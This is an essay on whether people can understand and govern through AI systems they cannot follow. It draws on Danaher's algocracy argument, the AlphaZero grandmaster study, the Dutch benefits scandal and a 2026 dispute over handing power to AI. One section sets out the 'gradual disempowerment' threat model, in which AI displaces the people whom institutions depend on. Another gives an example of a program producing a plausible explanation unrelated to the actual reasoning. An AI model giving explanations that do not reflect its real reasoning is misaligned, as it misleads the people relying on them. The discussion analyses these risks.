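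Mario Krenn, a physicist who uses AI to design experiments, has warned that AI may give physicists solutions they cannot understand. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), he and his colleagues imagined an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. Such an oracle would transform technology, but they thought scientists would still want to know how it made its predictions. Under a test they adapted from the philosopher Henk de Regt, scientists understand something if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's typical consequences without an exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as fast-moving particles can see at once that heating it in a closed tin will raise the pressure.

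Krenn later worked with Rana Adhikari and others on detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space from colliding black holes. Their program tried out arrangements of lasers and mirrors in simulation, and Adhikari found its early designs incomprehensible. One added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates. After months of work, the team recognised that the ring probably reduced quantum noise, using a method that Russian physicists had described decades before but nobody had tried in an experiment.

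Physicists have more practical reasons than mathematicians to want an explanation. A simulation includes only the disturbances its programmers thought of, so it cannot guarantee that a real detector will work, whereas a kernel can guarantee that a theorem is correct. If the finished detector is too noisy, engineers will need to know what the ring is for before they can decide whether to adjust or remove it.

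### Teaching chess grandmasters what a program knows

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Some of the best evidence that people can learn from machines stronger than they are comes from chess players, who have had such machines for decades. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess only by playing against itself. They looked for ideas that it used and human players did not.

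To choose a move, AlphaZero compares many ways the game could continue. The researchers recorded its activations along the best continuation and along a worse one, and searched for simple patterns that were consistently stronger along the best one. They treated each pattern as a possible idea, though many could be useless or already familiar. To filter out useless ideas, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed an idea and kept the idea only if this version then chose better moves in new positions. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games and dropped ideas that the human games expressed just as well.

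Four of the world's top grandmasters then each solved puzzles built around some of the ideas, studied similar positions along with AlphaZero's preferred moves, and solved new puzzles about the same ideas. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

The study had only four players. If none of them had learned anything and each was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still improve one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. But these players had trained for most of their lives, so they had less room to improve through practice alone.

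The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, with no explanation in words, and found the common idea themselves. They could use it in their own games, but they did not learn how AlphaZero's network works. Specialists with access to the program's activations had to choose the examples. They had discarded every idea that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn this way.

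## Whether a society can govern itself through systems it cannot follow

Chess players who never learn AlphaZero's ideas can still play without it, but a tax office that has relied on one program for 20 years usually can't collect taxes without it, even if nobody there understands it any more. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to such "incomprehensible programs".

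### Programs that nobody dares to change

Weizenbaum was writing about ordinary software that teams had built over many years. Most of the programmers had left by the time an institution relied on it. Eurozine quotes his conclusion that nobody can know the criteria behind decisions that such a program makes or helps to make. He added that the criteria become "immune to change", because a programmer who alters a system without understanding it may break it for good, and that such systems "can therefore only grow".

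Self-government suffers more when people cannot change a system than when they cannot understand it. Voters can demand the end of a rule even if nobody can state it exactly. But if the rule is buried in the only program that pays pensions, a parliament that votes to remove it risks stopping the pensions.

In 1987 *Der Spiegel* published a debate between Weizenbaum and another computer scientist, Klaus Haefner. Haefner agreed that people were building systems "so complicated that we can no longer get a proper picture of them", and he thought a computer with unpredictable inner workings was dangerous. Weizenbaum's example that year was Globus, a simulation of the world economy. He doubted that anyone could ever properly comprehend the program, which had about 10,000 lines of code, roughly a fifth as many as the average iPhone app in 2013.

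The claim that such systems "only grow" was too pessimistic. In the late 1990s, institutions worldwide repaired old programs that stored years as two digits, and nearly all of these systems survived, though the work cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A ministry can replace a neural network with a newer one far more easily than it can rewrite a pension program, but it can't keep the rules it likes and remove the one it doesn't, because nobody can find either in the weights. And once the clerks who used to assess claims have gone, the ministry can change its supplier but can't easily go back to doing the work itself.

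### Danaher's threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher asks whether public decisions that depend on systems people cannot follow are still legitimate, meaning that the state has the right to impose them on people. By "algocracy" he means governance in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, not a seizure of power by machines.

Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts, or "epistocracy". Estlund says that even if some people are better at recognising good political outcomes, it does not follow that they should rule, because a procedure that coerces people must be justifiable to them in terms they can understand. Danaher applies the same requirement to algorithms.

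1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for participation and comprehension.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Suppose a tax agency uses a program to choose whom to investigate. Danaher thinks citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors the program uses, though not every detail, rather than just know that it picks likely tax evaders. Otherwise, in his view, the state does not treat them as moral equals.

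He gives three reasons why this is hard to achieve. Companies and agencies keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that programmers can't explain, and each new algorithm builds on many others. A legislature can act against secrecy at any time. Müller thinks democratic legitimacy may be a more urgent issue when even the experts don't know how a system reaches its outputs, because disclosure wouldn't solve the problem.

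Danaher's main illustration is less convincing. Amazon stocks some warehouses by putting each item wherever there is free shelf space. Anyone can understand this rule, but workers can no longer find anything without a computer, which is Weizenbaum's problem of dependence.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. For instance, an agency that cannot say why it fined someone may be unable to give her a fair hearing. This would turn Danaher's claim into one about consequences, and a state that found another way to guarantee fair hearings could keep its opaque system. Danaher would probably answer that the state already owes its citizens the ability to understand the laws they live under. Cases in which something went wrong cannot settle this disagreement, because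 both sides condemn them.

### Experts, better brains and personal assistants

Danaher looks for ways to keep both algocratic systems and public participation, because the systems can be useful. An understaffed tax agency can use them to find evasion its officials would miss, and a program may be easier to free of racial bias than a police force is.

One option Danaher considers is human review, which European law already required for some automated decisions when he wrote. He objects that people can't review what nobody can interpret. The later experiments on supervisors strengthen this objection, since people often missed errors even when they had a complete explanation. He also objects that where review is possible, citizens and judges would have to believe whatever experts told them, so rule by experts would replace rule by algorithms.

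This second objection goes too far. An auditor who reports to a parliament does not rule it, because the parliament can ignore her, hire a rival or close her office. Even if laypeople would lack the confidence to challenge experts, as Danaher suspects, they can let experts challenge one another, as courts do when engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed.

Another remedy is to enhance people with drugs or brain implants. Danaher suggested in 2013 that these could help citizens process more information and control distorting emotions. He now thinks this would fail on its own, because modest enhancement would raise everyone to roughly the level of the ablest people alive, who can't follow these systems either. He considers it more promising to also restrict public bodies by law to systems that the ablest people can follow, and use enhancement to bring everyone else up to that level. But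 he is pessimistic about getting there in time.

Even that combination would run into a problem that Danaher mentions only in passing. Suppose public bodies use 200 systems, and a brilliant person needs 40 hours to understand each one.

200 × 40 = 8,000 hours

That is more than four years of full-time work, and the agencies would have replaced many of the systems by the time she finished. Citizens will have to divide the work and trust one another's reports, however clever they become.

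Danaher quickly dismisses the idea that citizens could hold officials to account by recording them, because recordings give people data without showing how an algorithm used it. He takes personal AI assistants more seriously. They were a proposal in 2016, and chatbots have since made them common. He worries that users would depend on whoever built the assistant and come to defer to the assistant itself. His evidence came from chess, where a strong player could be a worse partner for a computer than a weaker player who trusted it more. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing, which makes his worry look better founded.

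He also argues that an assistant's processing doesn't give its user conscious understanding, any more than a calculator's does. That is true if the assistant only gives answers, but it can also teach. If it explains a tax rule to someone who can then apply the rule correctly to her neighbour's income, she understands the rule herself.

### What those in power must be able to explain

If no citizen can understand everything, the duty to explain has to take a form that a whole society can use. The philosopher Seth Lazar proposes one in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). He thinks people with power must justify what they use it for, how they use it and why they are entitled to use it. A wise and kind decision can still be wrong if the person who made it had no authority to make it.

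Lazar adds a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine that those with power over it use that power legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful can meet this requirement only if they can explain their decisions and the computer systems they use to make them. They owe this explanation to the whole community, whereas individual rights to explanation protect the person a decision affects.

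A tax agency can meet much of this duty without interpreting its network. It can name the official who answers for the system and publish the law that authorises it, what data it uses, the test results and the appeals procedure. But legitimacy also depends partly on what the network does. Suppose parliament allowed the agency to select people by how likely they are to evade tax, and citizens suspect that it singles out critics of the government. Anyone could check a simple points rule for this, while a network would need independent auditors to compare how often it selects critics with how often it selects other people with similar finances. If the rates are the same, the public has good evidence against the suspicion, even without an explanation of how the network works.

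The auditors could do this because someone had suspected political bias. If the network penalised people for a reason nobody had thought of, such as having recently moved back in with their parents, the comparison would not reveal it. Lazar's requirement is therefore a strong reason for governments to prefer readable models when they work about as well as unreadable ones, but it doesn't always rule out unreadable ones.

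### Governing what nobody comprehends

Citizens have never understood most of what governs them. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates or how engineers keep an electricity grid stable, and few people would call a country undemocratic for that reason alone. Danaher calls this reliance on experts a compromise that people should overcome if they can. But with 200 systems to understand, they probably can't, so it matters more whether they can control systems they don't understand.

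Engineers have long worked with systems they can't fully understand. Aircraft with electronic controls often carry several flight computers running different software written by separate teams, and two that agree can override a third. Eurozine points out that when engineers can't fully understand such systems in a reasonable time, they test and compare them rather than demand that people stop using them.

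Voters can also dismiss a government without knowing what went wrong, for example because hospital queues have doubled. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a self-learning risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the affair, a parliamentary inquiry condemned it in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. None of this required anyone to interpret the model's weights. But many families had been in debt for years by then, and the prime minister's party won the next election. Harsh laws and officials who applied them rigidly also caused much of the harm, so voters could not simply have blamed an algorithm.

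Liability could work faster, because it gives an institution a financial reason to reduce errors it can't explain. For example, if an agency's network wrongly refused 1,000 people a year and each lost €2,000, compensating them would cost the agency €2 million a year.

1,000 × €2,000 = €2 million

If extra checks costing €500,000 would halve the errors, they would save the agency €1 million in compensation, so it has a financial reason to introduce them. But if only one victim in ten realises that the refusal was wrong, the agency pays just €200,000 a year in compensation. The checks would then save it only €100,000, and it no longer has that reason. Liability therefore depends on victims knowing that something went wrong, though it doesn't require engineers who understand the network.

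AI could help people understand how they are governed. An assistant can read a 900-page budget, compare it with last year's and answer a pensioner's questions at any hour. It might explain public affairs better than governments ever have. How much people can rely on its explanations depends on what they can check them against. A reader can look up a clause the assistant cites, but she has no similar way to check its explanation of why the tax agency's network selected her.

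Eurozine describes an early case of a misleading explanation. One program identified a bird in a photograph and passed the name to a second program, which wrote that the bird was a Kentucky warbler because it was yellow with a black cheek patch and crown. The description sounded like the first program's reasoning but was unrelated to it. A government could also, deliberately or not, explain its decisions with reasons that had played no part in them, and citizens would then believe they were well informed.

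### When institutions need fewer people

Audits, elections and lawsuits depend on somebody powerful having a reason to care about the result. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if no AI system ever rebels.

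For example, a hypothetical government collects €100 billion a year, €60 billion of it from taxes on wages. Closing the country's training colleges would save €5 billion but reduce wages by a tenth, which would cost €6 billion in tax revenue, so the government keeps them open. Years later, AI does much of the work. Wage taxes bring in only €30 billion, and taxes on AI companies supply the other €70 billion. Closing the colleges would still save €5 billion but would now cost only €3 billion in tax revenue.

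The colleges could close without any minister wishing workers harm. Soldiers are a grimmer example. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse, and autonomous weapons would remove that worry. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area speed up losses in others, because those who gain economic power can use it to influence politics and culture. They think people could permanently lose their influence.

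Lost understanding does not cause this decline. Everyone in the example could do the government's calculation, and workers who understood it perfectly would still have lost their bargaining power, just as Marta, the courier, knew her company's pay rule but could not change it.

Replacing officials with AI systems removes witnesses. A clerk who receives an unlawful order knows about it, and she can refuse or call a journalist. If an AI system does her job, the ministry no longer has to persuade anyone to comply, and there may be no one to tell the public. When people can't follow how these systems make decisions, it is also harder for them to notice a slow decline in their own influence while they still have enough power to reverse it. So understanding is mostly useful early on, and people would have to act on it before they lost that influence.

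One objection is that votes don't depend on economic usefulness. Pensioners produce little, yet governments court their votes. Norway also remained a democracy after it found oil, even though its government then depended less on taxing ordinary people. This is encouraging, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before the oil, and Norwegians still do most of their country's work.

Others doubt that institutions will stop needing people altogether. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, the process would stop short of permanent disempowerment, though it could still go far enough to close the colleges.

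### The dispute of November 2026

Some people in the AI industry expect to hand over power deliberately. In October 2026 Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had largely accepted that AI would increasingly control companies and governing bodies. He urged his listeners to reject this "silent consensus", which he said was consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI company told her he did not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity, but could not "see any other option" once superintelligence existed.

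The argument became public on 25 November, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). According to the article's unnamed sources, it is common inside Anthropic to think that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Rival executives had already spoken against such ideas without naming the company. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said "I want people to have the agency over the future."

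Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps based on human values. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions.

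Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

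Not everyone believed Dario Amodei when he denied supporting a handover to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He is more troubled that companies reject a handover without having a better plan. The only alternative he knows of that is less bad than a handover is not to build superintelligent AI at all.

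The two sides differ less than the headlines suggest. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". He and Anthropic's CEO both run companies that sell AI to do more and more human work. A more useful question is therefore whether anyone can delegate tasks to AI without also letting it govern.

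Driving a car is clearly a task and passing a law is clearly governing, but the work of a tax agency is harder to classify. One AI system might choose whom to investigate, while others draft the guidance, answer appeals and forecast revenue for the budget. Each of these is a task, and nobody decides to let AI govern, yet the minister ends up signing papers she can't assess because everyone who could have advised her against them has left. Danaher's argument suggests that coercion is a better dividing line than the size of the task. AI can design a cancer drug without coercing anyone, and regulators can test the drug before patients take it. But choosing whom the state will investigate is coercive from the start, so a person should be able to follow that choice and answer for it.

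Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that in 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. This could happen even if nobody hands control to AI. But people have lived with a milder version of this problem for a long time. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks traded mortgage securities that many of their executives did not understand. Countries got through the crisis, but it did enormous harm to people who had never heard of these securities.

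### Responsibility and the ability to refuse

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI researchers at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life that the future of AI "is not pre-determined", and that people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject its applications" (English text reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*). This is the opposite of the intuition Ball found in the industry.

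The Pope warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. AFP's *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026) reports that he wanted the humans who develop such systems to bear clear responsibility for them. He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

His worry about personhood is reasonable. If a citizen could sue the tax agency's AI system, the minister might say that the complaint was no longer her responsibility, and the system could lose only the money someone had set aside for it. But holding only developers responsible would not be enough, because a company that sells a general-purpose model may not know that a ministry uses it to select people for investigation. Under the tracing condition, the minister who chose that use should answer for it too, and she can do so properly only if she can understand what the system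 can do and how it fails.

According to the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026), the Pope thought the most urgent challenge was to find international institutions that would put ethical principles for AI into practice. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a new international institution, a citizens' assembly that would help decide how fast the most advanced AI develops. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

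Such an assembly could decide what people want from AI without understanding neural networks in detail. Ireland had an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens discuss abortion before its 2018 referendum, and they heard from doctors and lawyers without becoming experts themselves. Members of an AI assembly could likewise hear rival experts on what the systems can do, how they have failed and who would bear the risks. But their decision might be hard to carry out. For example, they might vote to take AI out of the tax office when nobody who works there remembers how to assess a tax return.
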